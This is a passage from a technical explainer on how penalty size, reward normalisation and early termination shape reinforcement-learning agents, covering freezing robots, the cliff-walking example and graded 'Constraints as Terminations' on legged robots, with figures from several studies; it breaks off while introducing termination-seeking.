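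An earlier attempt with this reward used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and produced a model whose behaviour did not depend on p. GRPO samples several answers to each question and normalises their rewards within the group. He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards. If six of eight answers are right and two are wrong, the normalised advantages are 0.58 and −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9.

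They kept subtracting the mean but dropped the division. Averaged over eight tests, the smaller of their two models then declined about 19% of questions at p = 0.1 and 49% at p = 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every value of p.

Without the division, the large penalties at high p produced large gradients and unstable training. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all the rewards for a given p by (1−p)^b, which leaves the best decision unchanged because the factor is positive. With b = 0, the original reward, the model learned early to distinguish the levels of p, but its behaviour fluctuated sharply. With b = 1, no penalty exceeds 1, but the model failed to distinguish the levels. They chose to raise b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. The same scaling wouldn't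 solve the robot's problem of having two reward scales, because dividing all its rewards by 1,000 would still leave the reward for a fall 1,000 times as large in magnitude as the reward for a step.

Some designers normalise rewards before calculating advantages. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) trains a controller for power grids at risk of starting wildfires, where the penalty for a line failure can be orders of magnitude larger than the penalty for a typical step. It rescales each episode's rewards separately to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This allowed the same settings to work on grids of different sizes.

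The method is risky for safety, however, because the rescaled rewards of every episode add up to zero. The delivery robot's successful short trip, with rewards of −1 four times and then 19, becomes −0.5 four times and then 2. A fall with a penalty of 1,000 becomes 0.5 four times and then −2. The fall's final reward is still negative, but it is no larger in size than the delivery's, and a penalty of a million would give almost the same numbers. The controller's evaluation uses the original rewards, so it can still reveal a policy that takes too many risks.

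Normalisation can also go wrong when the penalty depends only on the final state. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle that had to finish a trip of 3,605 steps with its battery between 54.8% and 55.2% full. The return from an early step includes thousands of later rewards and usually varies more than the return from the last step. If the learner divides both by one overall standard deviation, the signal at the last step becomes too weak. They therefore normalised each time step separately across 48 parallel trips. This correction matters most when ordinary rewards cause much of the variation, because a terminal penalty large enough to dominate every return would make all the steps vary about equally.

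Their method met the battery target on 75.4% of trips late in training, compared with 27.4% for a version of PPO that adjusts its penalty automatically. Their method also ranked trips by how well they met the target, so the normalisation alone may not explain the difference.

Rownak and colleagues then varied the weight of the penalty, using one random seed. The controller met the target on 39.8% of trips with a weight of 100, 79.7% with 350 and 49.2% with 1,000. They attribute the drop at 1,000 to the noise that the larger penalty added to the gradients. A designer who tunes a penalty this way will choose 350 because training works best with it, regardless of how much a missed target matters.

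## How penalties make agents stop exploring or acting

A timid agent gives up its task, often by standing still, to avoid a penalty. This can happen for two reasons, which need different remedies. In learned timidity, a good policy exists, but the agent is still so unskilled that it scores worse by trying than by waiting, so it stops trying and never improves. In optimal timidity, waiting is the best policy even for a perfectly skilled agent, because every useful action carries some risk and the penalty outweighs the reward.

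### The robot that waits

In a version of the delivery robot example with no per-step penalty, a delivery still earns 20 points, a fall incurs a one-time penalty P, and waiting until the episode ends earns 0. The long route is still safe, so a robot that knew the way would earn 20 points on every trip.

At the start of training, though, the robot moves almost at random. It falls down the stairs on 20% of its trips, reaches the destination on 2%, and wanders about until time runs out on the rest. The expected return from exploring is

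0.02 × 20 − 0.2 × P = 0.4 − 0.2P

Waiting is better once P exceeds 2. At 980, the penalty at which the original robot changed routes, each exploratory trip would lose 195.6 points on average.

The estimated penalty for trying is accurate, but only at the robot's present skill level. If the robot stops trying because of that estimate, it can't learn to move better.

Occasional random actions are unlikely to take the robot along the long route, which requires 15 moves in the right order. Many learners use ε-greedy exploration, picking the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.1, the robot can wait or move in four directions, and waiting looks best everywhere. The robot then moves on only 8% of its steps, or about four times in a 50-step episode, and in random directions.

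### When waiting is the best policy

Now suppose the long route is closed, so even a skilled robot has to pass the stairs and falls 1% of the time. Its expected return is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01P, or 19.8 − 0.01P. Once P exceeds 1,980, waiting is the best policy for the robot's reward, so more training can't help. If P is between 2 and 1,980, a robot that waits has failed to learn that passing the stairs is better. With the long route open, waiting is never the best policy, however large the penalty.

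A cost for each step makes waiting less attractive. At the original cost of 1 point per step, waiting out all 50 steps returns −50, while the short route returns 14.8 − 0.01P. A skilled robot with no other route would wait only if the penalty P exceeded 6,480.

Designers can often find out why an agent only waits by scoring a competent policy under the full reward. They might write that policy by hand or train it with a milder penalty. If it scores higher than waiting, the agent has failed to find a better policy. If it doesn't, waiting may well be optimal, although a better policy could still exist.

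The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd stops or moves far too cautiously because nearly every available action looks risky. Poor training can't fully explain this, because planners that don't learn also freeze. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) gives the example of a standard geometric planner that looks for velocities at which the robot will not collide with anyone. In a dense crowd there may be no such velocity, so the planner stops the robot.

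### Random slips at the edge of a cliff

Exploration can also make an agent more cautious without making it give up. The standard demonstration is the cliff-walking exercise, in which the agent loses 1 point per move and 100 for stepping off the cliff. Sutton and Barto use it in the *Q-learning* section of their textbook to compare Q-learning with a similar method called SARSA.

Q-learning and SARSA differ in one term of the target. Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best next action. SARSA uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next, even if it picked that action at random. Q-learning therefore values each state as if the agent would always take the best action from then on, while SARSA's values include the effects of random actions.

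In the experiment, both agents chose a random action 10% of the time. With four directions to choose from, an agent beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of stepping off it by accident, an expected penalty of 2.5 points per move. The usual board has ten squares along the edge, so the expected penalty for walking past all of them is about 25 points. Walking one row further from the edge adds only two moves.

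SARSA therefore learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learned the shortest path, along the edge, and sometimes fell off during training. It received less reward per episode than SARSA, even though it had learned the values of the optimal policy. Sutton and Barto note that both methods would converge to the optimal path if ε gradually shrank to zero.

If the penalty were 1,000 instead of 100, SARSA would lose an expected 25 points for each step along the edge, which would further favor a path away from it. Q-learning's preferred path would stay the same, because an agent that never slips never incurs the penalty, but each accident in training would lose ten times as many points. SARSA's path suits an agent that will keep slipping, while Q-learning's suits one that stops exploring after training and has no other source of error. Both conditions are strong assumptions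 for a robot near a staircase.

The waiting robot's calculation resembles SARSA's because the value of setting out includes the effects of all the robot's own mistakes. Q-learning with a separate estimate for each state would avoid this, because a fall would lower only the value of the last step onto the stairs. The robot would still have to find the destination, however, and with a neural network the fall might also change the estimated values of other actions.

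Variants of Q-learning can also become cautious if the designer adds a reward for randomness. Massiani and colleagues tested one on a version of the cliff task. The agent can earn a randomness reward of up to ln 4, about 1.39, in a state with four safe actions, but only about 1.10 in a state with three. An agent that stays safe therefore earns less near the edge, where fewer actions are safe. As the researchers increased the weight on randomness, the most probable path moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. They regard this as an advantage because the agent can then withstand stronger disturbances than it met in training.

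### What different penalties did in practice

*ROSARL* measured how the size of a penalty affects learning time. In one of its gridworlds, an agent earned 1 point at the goal, lost 0.1 per step and had a quarter of its moves replaced by random ones. The researchers varied the penalty for touching lava from 0 to 5 and reported that large penalties slowed learning. Timidity isn't the only possible reason, because learning also slowed in the paper's chain walk, where the researchers used value iteration, a method that calculates values from a known model without exploring.

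The trade-off can be abrupt. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a sweep over penalties in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on the Game of Life, where cells live or die according to their neighbours. The penalty applies to side effects, such as disturbing patterns the agent should leave alone, so it covers gradual damage rather than a single catastrophe.

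In a task where agents had to remove patterns, small penalty coefficients made little difference. As the coefficient rose above about 0.35, performance collapsed, and side effects soon fell almost to zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. No intermediate value combined good performance with few side effects. Performance fell before safety improved, so both were poor at some values.

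Agents that had to create patterns did worse. They could earn up to 75 points for the task and up to 25 for speed, minus 200 times the side effects. An agent that did nothing would have scored zero, and every agent in the sweep scored less. In a third task, finding an exit, larger penalties reduced side effects, but the agents never learned to avoid the fragile patterns reliably. Weights & Biases concludes that training a safe agent isn't always a matter of finding the right balance. The results don't show whether a better policy existed in the pattern-creation task, so we can't tell whether the agents learned to be too timid or whether timidity was optimal.

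In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side of the centre line, while staying within 1.8 metres of that line. One version of a standard learner received a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted area, and another received a penalty of 1,000.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical sideways error |
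|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m |

For comparison, a vehicle that drove straight down the middle would have a sideways error of 1.77 metres. The large penalty prevented every violation but made the vehicle follow the path much less closely. Yun and colleagues' method adjusts any action that would put the vehicle where it could not safely recover. It was just as safe as the learner with the large penalty and had smaller errors in speed and heading. Its policy would therefore almost certainly score higher under that learner's own reward, which means at least part of the learner's caution came from failing to find the best policy.

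The best penalty size also depends on whether the task and the safety rule conflict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) studies agents trained with a safeguard that replaces unsafe actions and a penalty for each replacement. In a simulated quadrotor task, the safeguard intervened less often only when the penalty was high. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, agents learned best with a low penalty. The most direct actions there were usually unsafe, so the penalty worked against the task reward.

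Sometimes a much larger penalty makes an agent neither safe nor overly cautious. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars that it could not sense. The standard penalty was 0.2 for each step in contact with a pillar, and Hao also tried 5 and 10.

At a penalty of 5, the arm passed about 10 millimetres from the pillars on average, the same as before. At a penalty of 10, the average gap grew to 17 millimetres and the collision rate fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, but the arm kept more than 20 millimetres away in only three of ten training runs. It still reached the target safely on about 90% of attempts. It probably kept moving because it could always go round the pillars and because it lost reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, even when it stood still.

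A collision penalty also has no effect on how close the arm passes to a pillar, as long as it doesn't touch. Hao therefore added a penalty that grew as the arm came within 80 millimetres of a pillar. The average gap rose to 48 millimetres, but the paths became about 19% longer. At the end of training, the arm reached the target on 93.5% of attempts, compared with 99.0% without the extra penalty. Most of the missed targets were at the far edge of the target area, and Hao did not establish why.

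### Agents that freeze

In the island exercise from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent lost 1 point per step. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used a version that rewarded the agent only at the goal, as in the example of the waiting robot. Entering the water brought a penalty and ended the episode. The researchers varied the start, the goal and the shape of the island so that the agent could not memorize a route.

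The agent explored at first, fell into the water, and then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit. (It had no action for standing still.) Its value estimates were low everywhere, not just beside the water. When its observations also included the distance to the nearest water, the agent learned to tell risky squares from safe ones and reached the goal. The reward and the islands were the same in both cases, so the first agent had learned to be too cautious.

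Mani and colleagues attribute it to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences on what it learns later. Early penalties discourage exploration, and the agent then learns from an ever narrower range of states. Resetting the network periodically is a known remedy for primacy bias because it makes the agent explore again. In the island environment, however, resets caused significantly more failures and hardly improved performance, since the agent had to rediscover the water each time.

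Explicit constraints can have the same effect. Mani and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it, using a method that limits the expected number of drops per episode. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but did the task less well. At a limit of 0.01, or one drop in a hundred episodes, it stopped moving. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a limit close to zero, agents often either fail to improve or exceed the limit anyway.

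Mani and colleagues' remedy is a second network that uses the agent's past experience to predict how many steps away the nearest failure is. The agent receives this prediction along with its usual observations. At a limit of 0.1 drops per episode, adding the prediction raised the hand's average score from 4,154 to 7,176 and reduced drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797. Changing the penalty alone rarely improves both performance and safety.

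Researchers measure freezing among robots in crowds in several ways. *TASC* (2026), a study of service robots among pedestrians, counts the episodes that reach the 20-second limit without a collision or an arrival, and calls this the standard proxy. The count can include robots that are slow or lost as well as frozen ones. *HiCrowd* (2026) instead reports the percentage of time steps when the robot's speed is zero. That measure would miss an agent like the one on the island, which kept moving but got nowhere, so it seems sensible to report both.

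Zhang and colleagues warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing in dense crowds, where collisions are rare but critical events in the robot's experience. They added a smoother penalty for coming too close to people and reduced its weight as the crowd became denser. Without that reduction, the total penalty would grow with the number of people nearby, whatever the robot did. They trained the robot with 11 to 16 pedestrians in an area of 3 by 3 metres and tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in more than 99% of episodes, which suggests that it almost never froze, but it reached the goal without any collision in only 86%.

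### Raising the penalty gradually

Whether a penalty stops an agent from trying depends on how skilled the agent is. For the robot with no step cost, trying beats waiting as long as

P < 20 × (chance of a delivery) / (chance of a fall)

The table applies this to a robot that gradually improves.

| Deliveries | Falls | Largest penalty at which trying still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 10% | 100 |
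| 90% | 2% | 900 |
| 99% | 1% | 1,980 |

A penalty that suits a skilled robot would stop a beginner from moving at all. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest phasing in a car's collision penalty, raising its effective weight as the car's skill grows. The designer first sets the true penalty from the level of risk that would be acceptable on real roads. The lower penalties used before then are only a temporary aid to learning, so once they end, the best policy is the same as if the true penalty had applied throughout.

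That guarantee covers only the best policy. While the penalty is low, the agent still causes real accidents. A robot at the first stage in the table falls about 200 times in 1,000 trips. These falls hardly matter in a simulator, but in a building they could break robots or injure people. Gradual penalties therefore make most sense in simulation, or where something else prevents the harm.

The agent may also pick up bad habits if the penalty rises slowly from zero. At the original cost of 1 point per step, the robot's best policy is to pass the stairs whenever the penalty is below 980, so it may spend most of its training perfecting that dangerous route. By the time the penalty passes 980, it may hardly ever try the long route. If the robot learns from stored experience, its records may contain many falls with the earlier, smaller penalties, and the designer has to recalculate those rewards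 each time the penalty changes.

The timing of the increases matters too. Suppose the penalty reaches 100 on a fixed schedule while the robot still falls on 20% of its trips and delivers on 20%. The formula gives a limit of 20, well below the penalty, so the robot starts waiting and stops improving. Tying each increase to the measured rates of deliveries and falls seems safer.

*ROSARL* sets the penalty from the agent's own value estimates. This penalty also starts at zero and rises during training, but it may rise too quickly. For the robot with no step cost, the first successful delivery would raise the penalty to at least 20, ten times the level at which an untrained robot stops attempting deliveries.

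Another option is to relax the collision penalty during training and add a reward based on the predicted risk of hitting someone, as *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* describes for navigation in crowds. The agent can then learn about danger from near misses as well as collisions.

The designer can also skip the beginner's stage by starting from a policy that already has some skill, as Knox and colleagues suggest. Yun and colleagues did this in a second task, where a simulated quadrotor had to fly a loop beneath a height limit, because they expected the penalties to cause poor exploration. With the large penalty, 99.9% of episodes were free of violations, compared with 47.3% with the small one. The typical position error rose only from 1.00 to 1.14 metres, a much smaller loss than in the path-following task. The tasks differ in other ways, so the skilled starting policy may not fully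 explain the smaller loss.

None of these methods guarantees that the agent will become skilled enough to make acting worthwhile under the true penalty. Suppose the robot's only route passes the stairs, and at best it delivers on 90% of its trips and falls on 2%. It will start waiting once the penalty passes 900. If the designer has good reason to set the penalty at 980, waiting is the right outcome, because the robot isn't yet safe enough to use. Lowering the penalty to get it moving again would mean accepting more falls just because the robot had failed to learn.

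## Ending episodes on violation instead of adding a penalty

A designer who worries that a large penalty will stop an untrained agent from trying can omit the penalty, or keep it small, and end the episode at the first violation. The agent then loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode. An untrained agent has little to lose, but the loss grows as the agent improves, so the deterrent strengthens without a schedule. Some researchers end the episode at any violation, while others remove only a share of the future reward, depending on the size of the violation. Robots with dozens of limits have learned to walk with the second method when they learned nothing with the first.

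### The early-terminated decision process

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) converts a task with an explicit constraint into an ordinary one that any standard algorithm can learn. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) The new task tracks the total cost so far. While the total stays within the budget, the moves and rewards are the same as in the original task. Once it exceeds the budget, the agent enters an absorbing state and receives a termination reward r_e, which the designer chooses.

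If the termination reward r_e is low enough, the best policy in the task that ends episodes on violation is also the best policy in the constrained task. The proof covers deterministic environments with fixed-length episodes. A policy that stays within the budget never reaches the absorbing state, so its return is the same in both tasks. A policy that exceeds the budget receives its rewards up to the violation, plus r_e. A low enough r_e makes that total less than the return of the best policy that stays within the budget.

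The termination reward, r_e, is a one-off penalty. With a 1% chance of falling, the delivery robot still takes the short route unless r_e is below −980, so early termination doesn't change how the robot trades off reward against risk.

What it can reduce is the amount the agent has to learn. An agent that will never be allowed to operate in lava doesn't need to know how to move around in it. Sun and colleagues put a number on this for the case where a violation means entering a set of forbidden states that the agent can't leave. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the number of states. Early termination merges all the forbidden states into one, so the worst-case regret shrinks by a factor of at least

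(all states) / (all states − forbidden states + 1)

On a board of 256 squares with 100 squares of lava, the factor is 256/157, or about 1.6. The saving may be larger in practice because the episodes are also shorter. But in the worst case Sun and colleagues use for the constrained task, the constraint rules nothing out, so the factor comes from comparing two different problems and doesn't establish a saving on any particular task.

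Their experiments with walking robots are better evidence. They trained a simulated hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid without the usual alive bonus. Both algorithms they tried learned to walk or hop when a fall ended the episode, but neither did when the episode continued after a fall.

### Limited state visitation

An agent whose episodes keep ending early sees only a small part of its environment. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation and identify it as the main difficulty of their method. In their example, an agent moves at random from the centre of a map with lines of lava. It visits most of the map if it can cross the lava, but rarely gets far from the centre if touching lava ends the episode. Its neural networks then have to extrapolate the values of states farther out.

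Sun and colleagues take their remedy from meta-learning, in which one agent trains on many related tasks and learns to infer from recent experience which task it faces. They treat different starting states as different tasks. A small recurrent network, which has a memory, condenses the agent's last few states, actions and rewards into a "context". The policy and value function receive this context along with the current state.

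They added the context network to TD3, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, and tested it in mazes with lava. Episodes lasted 32 steps. The agent lost 0.1 points per step until it reached the goal and earned 30 points for each step it spent there. The termination reward was −10, lower than the −3.2 an agent would get by wandering for the whole episode, so the agent could never lose fewer points by touching lava to end the episode early.

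| Method | Successes in the easy maze | Successes in the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 without the context network | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Early termination with the context network | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The agent can choose well from its position in the maze alone, so a memory of past steps shouldn't help by itself. Sun and colleagues conclude that the context network helps the agent generalise from states it has seen to states it hasn't. As evidence, they report that the network had a large advantage over plain TD3 when every episode started at the centre, the setting that most limits which states the agent visits.

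Other tasks allowed some violations. One let a simulated vehicle touch hazards up to 25 times per episode, and another let the agent hit a bomb in one game out of ten. Tracking how many violations remain requires extra inputs, so Sun and colleagues allowed none and ended the episode at the first violation. In a driving task where they compared the two approaches, ending at the first violation gave lower constraint costs and higher rewards. Lowering r_e made the agents more cautious and slightly reduced both costs and returns.

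A zero budget, which ends the episode at the first violation, fails when the task requires a violation. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts inside a ring of unsafe ground and whose budget allows one crossing. If the first step onto the ring ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do outside.

Costs are also harder to compare when some methods end episodes early, because a robot that stops at its first violation can record only one, however badly it would have behaved afterwards. *LOCU* (2026), which tests methods for handling several constraints at once, therefore runs every episode to its full length. After a fall, the simulation holds the robot's state and reward fixed until time runs out.

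### Removing a share of the future

In *CaT* (2024), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues introduce Constraints as Terminations, a graded version of early termination. They train Solo-12, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, under more than 60 constraint terms. These include limits on each joint's torque and speed, limits on how hard each foot hits the ground, and style rules such as keeping the body level on flat ground.

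At every step, the learner computes a number δ between 0 and 1 and removes that share of the current reward and of all future reward:

δ = the largest value, over all constraints i, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it is within the limit. The cap pᵢ is the largest share that constraint i can remove. The scale mᵢ is a running average of the largest violations of that constraint, which the learner updates after each batch of experience:

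mᵢ ← τmᵢ + (1 − τ) × (largest violation of constraint i in the batch)

The decay rate τ lies between 0 and 1. The formula divides each violation by its own scale, so torque and speed violations are comparable and the designer doesn't have to weight them by hand.

Adding the method to PPO takes a few lines of code. After collecting a batch, the program computes δ for each step and multiplies the step's reward by 1 − δ. It then writes δ into the field that normally contains 1 if the episode has terminated and 0 if it hasn't. The one-step target for the value function becomes

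y = (1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

The target is the ordinary one when δ = 0 and zero when δ = 1. A zero target is slightly harsher than an ordinary termination because the agent also loses the reward for the current step. The simulation doesn't reset after a violation, so the robot carries on from where it is and can learn how to get back within its limits.

Solo-12 should not apply more than 3 newton metres of torque at any joint. Suppose the running scale for this constraint is 1.5 newton metres, the reward for the step is 1, the next state has a value of 100, and γ is 0.99. Without a violation, the target is 1 + 99 = 100.

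| Torque (newton metres) | Violation | Target with a cap of 0.05 | Target with a cap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 98 | 90 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 95 | 75 |
| 6.0 | 3.0 | 95 | 75 |

At 3.6 newton metres, the violation is 40% of the scale, so a cap of 0.25 gives δ = 0.1 and the robot loses 10 of its 100 points. It would accept this loss only if the extra torque raised the total of its current and future reward by more than 11%, since 90% of 111 is about 100. Because the loss is a percentage of that total, multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't change the trade-off.

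Repeated violations lower the value much more because the losses compound. A robot that earned 1 point per step but exceeded its torque limit on every step, with δ = 0.1 each time, would have a value of about 8 instead of 100.

Chane-Sane and colleagues raise the cap on termination probability for most constraints from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can break these "soft" constraints with little consequence early on, while it learns to walk. Collisions of the body or knees and excessive foot forces have a cap of 1 throughout. The running scale also makes the constraints stricter as the largest violations shrink. With the cap at 0.25, if the robot's largest torque violations fall from 1.5 to 0.6 newton metres, the termination probability for a violation of 0.6 eventually rises from 10% to 25%.

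The method requires rewards that are never negative, because removing a share δ of a negative total would increase the reward for violations. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, recommend making each term non-negative too. Their robot, which has four legs and an arm, often uses a lot of power when it breaks limits. A violation would multiply a penalty for power use by 1 − δ, shrinking the penalty when power use was high. They reward low power use instead, so high power use reduces the reward and a violation reduces it further.

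### Why strict termination learned nothing

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared the graded method with two stricter ones and with a version of PPO that adds penalties for violations. They used each method to train a simulated robot to walk on flat ground, and the two stricter methods failed completely. The figures are averages over four training runs, and the last column gives the share of time when at least one joint exceeded its torque limit.

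| Method | Total reward | Torque violations |
|---|---|---|
| Strict early termination, modelled on Sun and colleagues | 0 | – |
| Graded termination with every cap set to 1 | 0 | – |
| PPO with penalties | 593.2 | 8% |
| Graded termination with rising caps | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The researchers say the zeros probably arose because an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint. If it broke each of 60 constraints on 5% of steps, independently of the others, only 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, of its steps would be free of violations. On the rest, strict termination sets the target to zero whatever the robot does, so a slightly better step gets the same target as a terrible one. By contrast, the agent in Sun and colleagues' mazes started in a safe place and had only one thing to avoid.

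The second row of the table suggests that grading alone isn't enough. With every cap at 1, a small violation still removes less reward than a large one. But δ depends on the worst of 60 violations, and for a flailing robot at least one of them is usually close to its recent maximum, which puts δ near 1. Low caps at the start of training leave the robot some reward that it can learn to increase.

The graded method did better than the penalty method on both measures, and its results varied less between runs. This comparison is less decisive, though, because Chane-Sane and colleagues used their own reproduction of the penalty method. They also had to turn two of the style constraints into rewards, since the penalty method had difficulty converging otherwise.

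They also tested the trained policies on a real Solo-12, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The robot succeeded on 79% of attempts and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time. It did worst at climbing stairs sideways, succeeding on only 42.5% of attempts and often not attempting the climb, an example of the excessive caution that large penalties can also cause. In another version, the researchers made following the commanded speed a constraint instead of a reward, so that standing still was a violation. Success at climbing stairs sideways rose to 85% and overall success to 91%, but torque violations rose to 1.7%.

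### Later uses on robots

*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to robots that learn by imitating recorded movements. It limited how hard the feet could hit the ground. The maximum probability of ending an episode on a violation stayed at zero for most of training, so that the robots could first acquire skills, and was then raised to 0.1 or 0.2. In the best of five training runs, the share of time spent above the impact limit fell from 0.72% to 0.02% for H1, a simulated humanoid, and from 0.66% to 0.04% for Solo-12.

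Falls showed no such improvement. They rose from 0.02% to 0.34% of episodes for the humanoid and became slightly rarer for Solo-12. The constraint covered only contact forces, so there was little reason to expect fewer falls. A designer who wants to prevent a particular catastrophe has to include it, or something that reliably precedes it, among the constraints.

A learning signal that comes only after a violation can also be too late. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) points out that Constraints as Terminations gives no signal until the robot has crossed a limit. Its alternative removes a small share of future reward as the robot approaches the limit and a larger share once it has crossed. This gives the robot an incentive to keep some distance, as Hao's robot arm had when it lost reward for passing close to a pillar.

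*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier version of the lunar robot, which has to place its hand precisely while standing on rough ground. In simulation, the 2026 version had an average position error of 3.2 centimetres. It spent up to ten times less time violating its soft constraints than a robot trained without them, and never violated a hard one. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues still expect some violations of soft constraints, which they describe as strong preferences, because the best policy will break a limit whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss. Only the worst violation counts at each step, so a robot that is already badly breaking one limit loses nothing more by slightly breaking another.

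### One scale for several phases

The running scale works poorly when what is normal differs greatly between phases of a task. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found this with a simulated spacecraft that removes debris from orbit. The spacecraft approaches a tumbling object, presses it between two arms and stops its rotation. While it holds the object, the spacecraft's body should drift no faster than 0.01 metres per second.

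During the approach, however, the spacecraft has to move at about 0.1 metres per second. If the same limit applied throughout, the approach would exceed it by 0.09 on every trip, and the running scale would settle there. A drift that exceeds the limit by 0.01 during the capture would then look minor. With a cap of 0.25,

δ = 0.25 × 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.03

The constraint would have almost no effect in the phase the designer wrote it for. Raising the cap would help only a little, since even a cap of 1 would give a δ of about 0.11.

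The researchers solve this by using two constraints with separate scales. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies. The tight limit of 0.01 applies only while the arms are touching the object, so the approach can't affect its scale. A violation of 0.01 during the capture is now about the largest violation of that constraint, so with a cap of 0.5 it removes about half of the future reward.

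The limit on the debris's spin also applies only during contact. The debris spins during the approach whatever the spacecraft does, so a limit that always applied would remove reward from the first step for something the policy can't yet influence.

In 1,000 simulated trials, a policy trained with the paired constraints succeeded 99.5% of the time. A comparison policy was trained with a single constraint whose limit switched from loose to tight on contact but which kept one running scale. It succeeded 23.8% of the time, approaching and grasping the object in every trial but usually failing to bring it fully to rest. The single constraint also had to use one cap instead of two, so the shared scale may not explain the whole difference.

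The successful policy never collided with the debris, but it exceeded the contact-force limit in 0.27% of steps. All the tests were in simulation, and the spacecraft researchers note that the method provides no worst-case guarantee.

The delivery robot could have the same problem if one speed constraint covered both the area near the stairs and open corridors, where the robot often goes much too fast. Violations would be measured relative to the large ones in the corridors, so the robot would hardly be punished for going slightly but dangerously over the limit at the top of the stairs.

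### The problem that graded termination solves

An explicit constraint usually limits the total cost of an episode. With graded termination, the agent instead maximises its reward subject to a minimum probability of "survival", meaning that no violation has stopped the reward by the time the episode would have ended anyway. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) works this out exactly, using the common interpretation of discounting in which every step has a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. Each violation then adds a further chance that the reward stops.

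In their experiments, the share of reward that remains after a step is

α = exp(−λ × sum of the step's violations)

This α corresponds to 1 − δ, and λ sets how severe the method is. The violations add up, so breaking two limits at once lowers α more than breaking only one of them, unlike in Constraints as Terminations.

Requiring a minimum survival probability differs from setting a cost budget. With λ = 0.2, violations that add up to 25 leave only 0.7% of the later reward. The agent then has almost no reward left to lose, so the method does little to stop the total from rising to 250. Milosevic and colleagues prove that two policies can have the same survival statistic even if one has an arbitrarily larger total cost. The two measures agree only when the violations follow a particular statistical pattern.

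Tests on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of tasks with cost budgets, partly fit this analysis. Across the collection, the method greatly reduced violations and kept rewards competitive. But in a task where a car has to press buttons, one version of the method either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward, depending on λ. In another task, neither version met the budget of 25 after a million steps, but one did after three million, with an average cost of 23.3.

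The method suits walking better, where exceeding a limit indicates a bad gait and the task doesn't set a total amount of violation that the agent may use up. Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles under limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. Its movements matched recorded human walking about as closely as those of a specialised method, and reached their best match after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the specialised method. Unlike PPO, the algorithm could also reuse stored experience, by recalculating α for old records with the current λ.

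The analysis also shows that the constant a designer adds to keep rewards non-negative puts more weight on safety, even if the designer added it only to make the method work. Solvers for constrained problems usually multiply the constraint by a weight, and here that weight is equivalent to a constant added to every reward. For the walking robot that earns 0.5 points per step, adding 1 to every reward tripled the reward lost in a fall. It also triples the reward lost to a graded violation, while the difference in reward between a fast step and a slow one stays the same.

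## Why agents seek termination when ongoing rewards are negative

An agent that expects to lose points by continuing can lose fewer by ending the episode, so it may learn to fail on purpose. This behaviour, called termination-seeking, usually arises because the reward function includes a small penalty for every step, which is a common design choice.

### When failing costs less than carrying on

An agent that maximises its return ends the episode whenever

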